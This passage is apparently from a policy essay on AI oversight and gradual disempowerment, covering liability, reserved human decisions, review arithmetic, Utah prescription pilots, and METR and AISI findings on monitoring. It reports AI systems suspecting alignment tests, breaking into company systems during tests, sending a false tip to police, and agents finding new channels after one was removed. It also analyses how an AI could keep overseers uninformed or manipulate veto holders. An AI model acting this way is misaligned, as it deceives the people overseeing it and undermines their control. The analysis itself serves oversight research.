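Suppose a business has $1 million in capital and uses 1,000 agents. If one agent causes $500,000 of damage, the business can pay for all of it. Now suppose the owner puts each agent in a separate company with $1,000 in capital. The total is still $1 million, but the victim can collect only $1,000. Putting five agents in each company would raise this to $5,000. Zucca finds that slightly larger companies like these still keep most of the protection from liability.

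Requiring insurance would not fully solve the problem. Insurers can normally cover many small companies because only a few have accidents at the same time. But if all 1,000 agents use the same model, one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Regulation often requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible outcomes. A shared failure with a one in 500 chance lies outside that range, so the rule gives companies almost no reason to prevent it.

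Zucca would count liability across all the entities that one owner controls, much as a spending cap can cover all of an operator's agents. He would also require developers to pay for harm caused by defects in their models and to hold capital to cover it. He calculates that a developer would have to keep nearly all of the losses that its customers could not pay, whereas financial firms that bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk.

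The same trick would get around a limit on how much property each AI-run company may own, unless the sandbox's administrators restricted how many companies one member may have or applied the limit to those companies' combined assets.

### People who own things on an AI's behalf

People could easily get around even a complete ban on AI ownership by owning the property themselves and doing as the AI says. Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, did not need to be a legal person, because Andon Labs signed the lease and employed the staff. Stan cites a 2023 article in *Science*, which Nay co-wrote, arguing that several states already have no law that clearly prevents an AI from running a company. Laws like Idaho's do not change this, because the company is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions.

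Salib and Goldstein point out that a capable AI system without legal rights could still persuade people to help it, or gain resources by making promises.

A ban would nevertheless make the AI's position less secure. Suppose a man keeps $1 million in his bank account on behalf of an AI. He could decide to keep the money, and the AI could not sue him. It could spread the money among 100 people, so that none of them could take more than $10,000, but then it would have 100 people to pay, any of whom might report it. This raises the cost of gaining power, the *k* in the earlier example of an agent choosing between three outcomes. (An AI that holds cryptocurrency in its own wallet avoids much of this cost.)

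This insecurity matters much less when people willingly hand control to an AI. The owners of a profitable investment fund run by an AI have no reason to steal the money, because the profits are already theirs. They can obey every law against AI systems owning property while the AI makes all the decisions. A ban on ownership therefore mainly counters instrumental pressure and does little about delegation pressure.

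An AI system could control assets it doesn't own, so a law would have to regulate who makes decisions about assets as well as who owns them. Ohio's bill tries to do this by barring AI systems from managing companies. But to enforce that rule, an inspector would have to distinguish a manager who considers an AI's advice from one who signs whatever it recommends.

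## Decisions reserved for people

Ohio's bill would keep AI systems out of company management altogether. Most rules on the subject let an AI do much of the work but reserve particular decisions for people, such as whether to refuse someone a loan or use a nuclear weapon. Such a rule counters delegation pressure more directly than a ban on ownership, because it stops owners from handing over a decision even when they would profit from doing so. However, a person can keep the legal authority to decide and still have no effect on what happens.

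### Making, vetoing, reversing and reviewing

A bank might divide the rights over a loan among several people. A loan officer decides whether to lend. The head of lending can veto a loan before the money leaves, but she cannot grant one that the officer refused. An ombudsman can reverse a decision afterwards, for example by ordering the bank to lend after all. An auditor can only review decisions, by reading the files and asking for reasons.

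Suppose the bank lets an AI make the decisions and people keep the other three rights. The veto protects the bank from bad loans but doesn't help applicants the AI wrongly refuses, because their cases never reach the head of lending. The ombudsman can help them, though perhaps too late for someone who has already lost the house she wanted to buy. The auditor's work mostly benefits later applicants.

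### Formal and effective authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of which would do serious damage. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she likes best. One who doesn't would be taking a big risk by picking a project herself, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

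(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the owner of an investment fund properly investigates 20% of trades, and her AI understands 95% of them. The AI then decides 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the trades, although she signs all of them. If the number of trades grows tenfold and she has no extra time to investigate them, she can investigate only 2%, and the AI's share rises to 93%, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

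In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior can do no better than rubber-stamp proposals, as long as they are good for her on average. Aghion and Tirole also attribute rubber-stamping to urgency. Company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it, because they have no time left to investigate. An uninformed superior still has some power if the subordinate can provide evidence that she can check, because she can refuse to sign until that evidence rules out the worst projects.

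A subordinate may prefer to keep its superior uninformed. In the model, it gains from helping her investigate only if *β*, the share of its best possible outcome that it expects to get when she chooses, is greater than *e*, the share of its projects that it understands. An employee who understands half of his projects benefits from briefing a boss whose choices give him 60% of what he wants. An AI that understands 95% of its projects would benefit only if its superior's choices gave it more than 95% of what it wants. So if an AI has aims of its own, becoming more competent gives it more reason to keep people uninformed.

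In the model, companies also have a reason to let employees decide, because people put more effort into finding good projects when nobody can overrule them. An AI presumably doesn't need that incentive, so this is a weak reason to give it formal authority.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

Since people cannot investigate everything, they have to choose which decisions to reserve. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose withholding three kinds of authority from AI systems:

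- making decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing software that copies itself
- directly controlling critical resources, such as computing clusters, weapons, energy controls and large financial accounts
- expanding their own permissions, abilities or number of copies without outside approval

Their argument for the first restriction is that small risks add up. If each action has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such loss in *N* actions is

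1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the risk per action, *p*, is one in a million, a company whose agents take 50,000 actions a day has about a 5% chance of at least one such loss each day, and a 78% chance over 30 days. Making the agents more accurate lowers *p*, but the company may respond by giving them more to do.

Shu and Wei present a theorem that people stay in charge if all three restrictions hold. They measure an AI's control by how many decisions it makes, how much each matters, how widely each one spreads, and what share take effect without a real chance of reversal. The restrictions cap this measure, but Shu and Wei do not prove that the cap is lower than the control people have. An AI that makes millions of small decisions, which people could reverse but never do, might score higher than a board that makes ten large ones a year. They also present no data and do not specify how costly a reversal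 must be before people should reserve the decision.

Whether a decision can be reversed is still a useful criterion for reserving it for people, but it isn't enough on its own. The size of the possible harm also matters, since sending an email to a customer is irreversible but usually harmless. Waiting can be irreversible too, as when a patient dies while an ambulance dispatcher seeks approval. Reversal can also become harder, for example after a company replaces its staff with an AI. People will reverse a decision, or switch off an AI that runs a company's accounts, only when the mistake would do more harm than the reversal, so that company has to put up with larger mistakes.

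Shu and Wei expect companies to weaken such limits gradually. A company might first automate recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exception handling. Each change brings a clear saving, while the loss of control is hard to see.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed general requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice their own tendency to trust its output too much, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

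These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products, and says the delay gives a European committee time to publish standards on how to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in the chapter containing Article 14.

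Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises, or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

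The word "solely" could have let a bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm every automated refusal. EU regulators' guidance limits this by requiring the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, a credit score can also count as the decision itself if the lender relies on it heavily. Even so, Article 22 mostly helps people who know that a machine refused them and have the time to object.

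In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. These are political commitments rather than treaties, and neither provides for inspections. The American commitment is broader because it also covers the information a president receives. This matters because a president with a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning of an attack would have formal authority, but might have little choice except to believe the warning.

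### What reviewers catch

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people were generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies required, and that the policies made flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. His evidence came from older systems, such as tools that score a defendant's risk of reoffending, and today's AI agents require far more decisions from people.

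In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Like the 97% approval rate, this result comes from Anthropic's case for letting its agent skip such requests. But even if real developers refused three times as often, they would still approve about 59% of dangerous commands.

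People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections probably happen because users changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong. Still, users reviewing a plan can compare it with what they want the agent to achieve, which they understand well.

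Experienced users also give up their veto more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The more experienced users interrupted it more, however, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

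Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, which suggests users had been following its work. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and interrupting comes too late once an agent has done something irreversible. Software is also unusually easy to check, because people can run it and see if it works.

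Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action. Such a policy would suit a company that sells agents, but the experiment with the testers also suggests that the conclusion is right. If a law required 50 approvals an hour, people would probably click to approve each action without checking it.

### Handing over personal decisions

No law requires people to make their private decisions themselves, and some people hand those to AI too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent Claude's messages word for word,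 and then came back for the next message.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which involved distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. The researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards, so these figures mostly measure the potential for harm. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote "it wasn't me". At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 18,000 such cases.

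Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Training models on such ratings could therefore encourage people to give up their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues note that deferring to an adviser is often sensible, and that people may like doing it. Reserving decisions for people is therefore a hard way to solve the problem, because nobody can force them to make decisions they would rather hand over.

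### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 1,667 hours a day, or 278 reviewers working six hours each. Five reviewers could check 900 actions a day, or 1.8% of the total.

Checking a random 1.8% of an agent's actions can reveal a pattern of harm but will usually miss a single harmful action, which has only a 1.8% chance of being in the sample. If the agent takes 100 harmful actions, the chance that at least one is in the sample is about 84%. But reviewers also have to recognise the harm. If they catch only 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 falls to about 22%.

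Reserving only the irreversible actions makes the work manageable. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, the company would have 400 such actions a day, which three reviewers could check in two minutes each. If each action deserved 20 minutes, the company would need 23 reviewers, still far fewer than 278. The estimate comes from Claude's own classification of single actions, and almost half of them involved software engineering, so a hospital or a bank might have a much higher share. Something also has to pick out the 400 actions, and an agent that mislabelled an action as reversible would avoid review. (Automated checkers, which could do the sorting, bring problems of their own.)

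Giving the veto to a few reviewers also makes them a target. According to *The Veto Variable*, a system with a kind goal could keep people safe and well while ensuring they never use their veto. Suppose five reviewers can veto a system that serves ten million people and aims to maximise everyone's total welfare. Even if manipulating the reviewers ruined their lives, the harm would count for only one two-millionth of the total. On the paper's simplest assumptions, if manipulating reviewers would bring the system 1% closer to its goal, at least 1% of the population, or 100,000 people, would have to hold the veto for the harm to outweigh the gain. The argument applies only to a system that is certain of its goal and assigns no value to being corrected.

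### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how a government can let AI take over a decision from people in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments there without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their faces and fill in their medical history, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes severe acne, oral drugs and pregnant patients, and that Nolla must report any harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours.

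HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physicians' oversight will shrink. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar design in an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs.

| What physicians do | Nolla (new prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
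|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Review each prescription afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Check a sample | At least 10%, once a month | Random samples |

At the first stage, physicians have a veto. At the second, Nolla's physicians review prescriptions weekly, so a patient may have used a cream for several days before anyone looks at the case, though the physician can still tell the patient to stop. At the third stage, most cases never reach a physician. Every prescription will still carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it.

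This is a sensible place to try a looser rule, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. But the patient numbers are small. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% if they found none in 500. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

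Doctronic's early results suggest how often patients would receive renewals that physicians would have stopped if physicians gave up their veto. Its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians therefore disagreed with a renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. If that rate continued without the veto, about 65 of the next 1,000 patients would receive a renewal that a physician would have stopped. The AI was not necessarily wrong whenever a physician disagreed, and the sample was small and relied on Doctronic's own physicians.

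The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state in a letter to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had expertise but could not veto the pilot, and the state kept it running but removed two drugs from the list. The protest may still have helped, because Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

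There is already pressure to expand the use of Nolla's app, which costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist in the US typically costs $150 to $300. Fadul told KSL that the company is exploring birth control and hopes to treat patients as young as 13. Hormonal contraceptives can have more serious side effects than acne creams, so a good record with creams would be weak evidence for loosening oversight of contraceptives.

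### What a real veto needs

A physician who is supposed to stop bad prescriptions needs enough time to look at each case. She also needs information besides the AI's score, such as the patient's photographs and history. Without it, she can only check that the prescription matches the score, which may be wrong for the patient.

Skill is harder to preserve. Fadul hopes AI will free dermatologists from basic acne cases so they can concentrate on melanoma. That would be a good use of their time, but dermatologists who no longer treat acne may become worse at spotting a bad acne prescription, and new ones may never learn to spot one.

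The physician also needs a workable alternative to offer. Nolla says its clinicians are available online around the clock, so a patient whose prescription she rejects can see one of them. Without such a service, a rejection might leave the patient with no treatment, and the physician would have good reason to approve a mediocre prescription. Utah's officials support the pilots partly because the state is short of health workers, so access to clinicians could become harder to provide as patients come to depend on the AI.

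Finally, using the veto must not count against her. Suppose her employer expects her to review 30 cases an hour, and each rejection requires a written explanation that takes half an hour. Every rejection puts her 15 cases behind, while approving a bad prescription has no consequences for her unless someone later finds the mistake. The employer could remove this penalty by lowering her target to allow for the time she spends on rejections, but it would have to pay for that time and accept that some patients would wait longer.

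## Who checks the systems, and how

A clinic that profits from quick approvals has little reason to find out which of its physicians' approvals were mistakes. Someone outside the clinic would have to notice the pattern of mistakes, trace it to the AI and have the authority to stop it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that AI agents should be overseen through rules like those of an institution, which would set out who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. These rules are meant to make compliance an agent's best option even if training has given it the wrong goals.

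### From a missing $40 to a paused model

In the earlier example, agents at 10,000 hospitals run the same model and send money to the same place. If each hospital sends $40, the total is $400,000.

A register of agents would help connect the payments. Each entry would name an agent's owner, model and permissions, so a payment company that became suspicious of the account could see that all the agents paying into it ran the same model. The register would also have to cover agents started by other agents. The certificates that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI-run companies would do a similar job, but only for those companies. Registration works only if payment and cloud companies refuse to serve unregistered agents.

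Investigators also need a record of what each agent did, kept where the agent cannot change it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display AI activity as carefully as any other security-critical equipment. One common method gives each log entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. If another organisation keeps a copy of the latest code, even the log's owner cannot rewrite the log without being detected. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

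Incident reports let someone compare what happened in different hospitals. In Utah, Nolla has 24 hours to report a harmful reaction, but a deadline helps only once somebody has noticed the harm. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover that its model had sent a made-up tip to the police. Hospitals might also keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. To address a similar fear among US pilots, NASA runs a confidential scheme that gives them some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes.

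The reports may show that a model is at fault without showing why. To find out why, outside reviewers need the developer's training records and internal test results, including the ones the developer would prefer not to publish.

Finally, someone must be able to pause the model, even though this will disrupt thousands of storerooms. Finding a problem does not guarantee a quick response. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Some reviewers cannot stop a model at all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, does not approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

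Oversight works only if registration, records, reporting, review and the power to act all work. If each works 90% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, oversight works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Improving review alone to 99% raises this only to 65%.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside review has been tested most thoroughly so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, meaning that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists.

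In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

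METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for a reason that may not hold for later models. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor will need a different safety argument.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports follow a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. Two later reviews covered the risks of AI automating AI research, one in May (METR, 2026) and one in November (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

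| METR's review | Did it agree with Anthropic's conclusion? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, March | Yes | Several supporting claims were weak |
| Automated research, May | Yes | The evidence presented did not establish the conclusion |
| Misalignment, October | Yes, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| Automated research, November | Yes | The models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

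These reservations are the most useful result of the reviews, because readers could not easily have worked them out from Anthropic's conclusions. They have also had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report after the May review. But METR could only ask for a better argument, and could not make Anthropic restrict a model until that argument existed.

### Seeing more and publishing less

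The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR saw much more when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR concluded that development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up their own work.

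That is a plausible reason, and METR could at least disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to stay on good enough terms with Anthropic to be given access again. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access. Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with the stricter independence standards for bank examiners, and notes that legal requirements for AI audits are still being developed. A law that gave reviewers a right of access would let them publish unwelcome findings without risking future access.

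Reviewing several companies at once could also make access easier to grant, because a company has less reason to fear that openness will put it at a disadvantage if its main rivals are open too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies could start operating without permission.

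Even a reviewer with full access needs something to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for telling whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught a model to do well on those tests. AI reviewers have no figure comparable to the required capital that bank examiners check, so calling their work an "audit" makes it sound more exact than it is.

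### AISI's warning about monitoring

If METR is right that risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, safety will depend more on monitoring as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. A follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), reports on AISI's tests of new models before their release. Many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

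*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes good test results harder to interpret. The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because of its suspicion, and a model that always suspected a test might always behave well.

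AISI's findings therefore weaken the case for accepting a promise of close monitoring in place of limits on what agents may do. They also suggest that a review needs an expiry date, because a monitoring system that worked for last year's model may miss more when used on this year's.

### Why AI has to do some of the checking

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much there can be to check. After learning that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At two minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 307,000 hours to review the flagged ones, or a year's work for roughly 200 people working six hours a day. Reading all 481 million at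 that rate would have taken more than 10,000 people a year.

AI checkers are fast and do not get bored by repeated approval requests. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that they are already the main oversight of AI agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these checkers from their own models, so a model may be reviewing the work of a closely related model. The paper proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that they cover every internal use and would notice a rogue agent. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

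AISI's leaders described a further risk in a letter to the British prime minister, according to a summary by the business news site Inc. Russia. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and mistakes that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. For example, if a checker overlooks a flaw in some training data and the company trains its next checker on the same data, the new checker may be even less likely to find the flaw.

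Having an AI do the checking is also a form of delegation. If a company's staff read only the AI's summaries, they are formally in charge of oversight, but the AI in effect determines what they learn. To learn some things independently, staff could read a random sample of the transcripts the AI passed as harmless and plant known faults to see how many it finds.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

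A company that adds a second checker to catch the first one's mistakes gains less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of faults. But if half of each checker's misses share a cause, such as a gap in the training data that both learned from, both will miss at least 5%.

If *m* is the share of faults that each checker misses and *s* is the share that all of them miss for a common reason, the share that gets past *n* checkers is

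*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))^*n*

With *m* at 10%, this gives the following results.

| Number of checkers | Missed by all, no shared cause | Missed by all, half of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third checker adds almost nothing in the last column. The company would do better to find a checker with different weaknesses, such as another developer's model, a simple program that looks for forbidden payments, or a person who knows the business. It could measure how much two checkers' weaknesses overlap by planting 1,000 faults. If each checker misses 100, they should miss about 10 of the same faults by chance, so 53 shared misses would be a clear sign of a common cause.

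Checkers that differ in every other way will still miss the same problems if they see the same incomplete evidence. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which the models had also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while preparing files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. More checkers reading the original transcripts would not have found it. The outside review helped before the reviewers had read anything, because preparing for it made Anthropic look at its records in a different way.

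### Agents that misbehave only in groups

AI agents that pass every test when tested alone can still cause problems together. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which agents in a market divided up commodities or competed less with each other, although nobody had told them to. Each agent was pursuing its assigned goal, so an inspector who tested them one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

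Eastern Eye describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents left each other messages in an internal database during a cybersecurity test. Researchers removed that channel, but the agents reportedly found another way to communicate, and one later tried to hack another company's systems. Tests therefore need to cover groups of agents as well as individual agents.

If one AI checker can read another's verdict, it may repeat the other's mistake, and the company loses much of the benefit of having two. Each checker should therefore reach its verdict before seeing anyone else's.

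It is also harder to establish who is responsible when many agents each contribute part of a result, a problem that researchers at Google DeepMind warn about. If five companies' agents each take one harmless-looking step towards a harmful outcome, a register can show who owns each agent but not which owner should have prevented the harm.

### Measuring a slow loss of influence

These checks could all miss gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence even though every agent behaves properly. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how far this has gone. They expect that economic growth could hide the change, which would make ordinary economic figures a poor guide.

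Suppose an economy's output grows from $100 billion to $300 billion a year, while workers' total pay grows from $60 billion to $90 billion. Workers earn 50% more, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 30%. The next section explains why this share matters for people's influence. The paper's account of the economy, culture and the state suggests several things to track.

| Possible indicator | Who collects it | How it could mislead |
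|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Statistics offices | A government could keep it high by paying people for work that nobody needs |
| Consumer spending as a share of the economy | Statistics offices | People may buy whatever an AI recommends |
| Share of business decisions that AI makes | A few AI companies, about their own work | A person may sign a decision that an AI in effect made |
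| Share of popular news, books and video that AI produces | No regular official count | Human authors may write what an AI-run platform promotes |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Finance ministries | A state may need people's taxes but not their cooperation as soldiers or officials |
| Share of laws and official decisions that AI drafts | No regular official count | Officials may rewrite a draft thoroughly or barely read it |

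Governments' existing figures mostly measure money. Decisions are harder to count, and the best numbers come from AI companies. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the AISI letter, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

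These are the companies' own estimates, and they measure how much work AI does, not how much it decides. A researcher who hands over the programming but still chooses the questions has kept most of the influence. AI companies also adopt their own products unusually quickly, so their figures may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere, but they are weak evidence about hospitals or courts today. For culture, one of the closest things to a measurement is Sharma and colleagues' study of people handing personal decisions to AI, which covered one week of conversations with one company's models.

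A more direct indicator would be what happens when people refuse to follow or use an AI. A ministry could publish how often its officials overturn an AI's recommendations, although a low rate could mean either that the officials have stopped thinking or that the AI is usually right. It could learn more by running one office without AI for a week each year and recording how much work still gets done. If the office managed 80% of its normal work one year and 30% a few years later, it would have become much harder for officials to take the work back, even if they had approved every step. The test would slow service for a week, so few ministries are likely to volunteer.

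## Keeping people's economic and political influence

Noticing that people are losing influence helps only if they still have enough of it to respond. Several proposals therefore try to strengthen people's position instead of restraining AI systems. Governments could tax AI, spread the ownership of capital, help everyone get an AI delegate that looks after their interests, and make courts and parliaments work faster. These measures aim to let people keep some influence after companies delegate work to AI, but they don't stop companies from delegating it.

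### Why governments and companies heed people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government funded by income tax has reason to provide good schools and fair courts, because educated people who can keep what they earn produce more to tax. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rival firms wanted to hire the same people. AI could weaken both the economic and the political leverage that people have.

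Drago and Laine use ancient warfare as an example of technology changing who held power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed states to arm much of the population. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. AI-controlled weapons could reverse this by letting a government fight without many soldiers. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions also shape societies, but they think incentives matter more in the long run.

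### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. One reason is that governments funded by resource revenue depend less on their people's taxes.

Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) therefore overstates its case when it says that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject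 poverty.

Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt. That motive might disappear if surveillance and cheap drones made revolt hopeless. Norway is a more encouraging case. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per person, but it already had a stable democracy, a competent civil service and working courts when it found oil. In another study they cite, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic avoided the harm.

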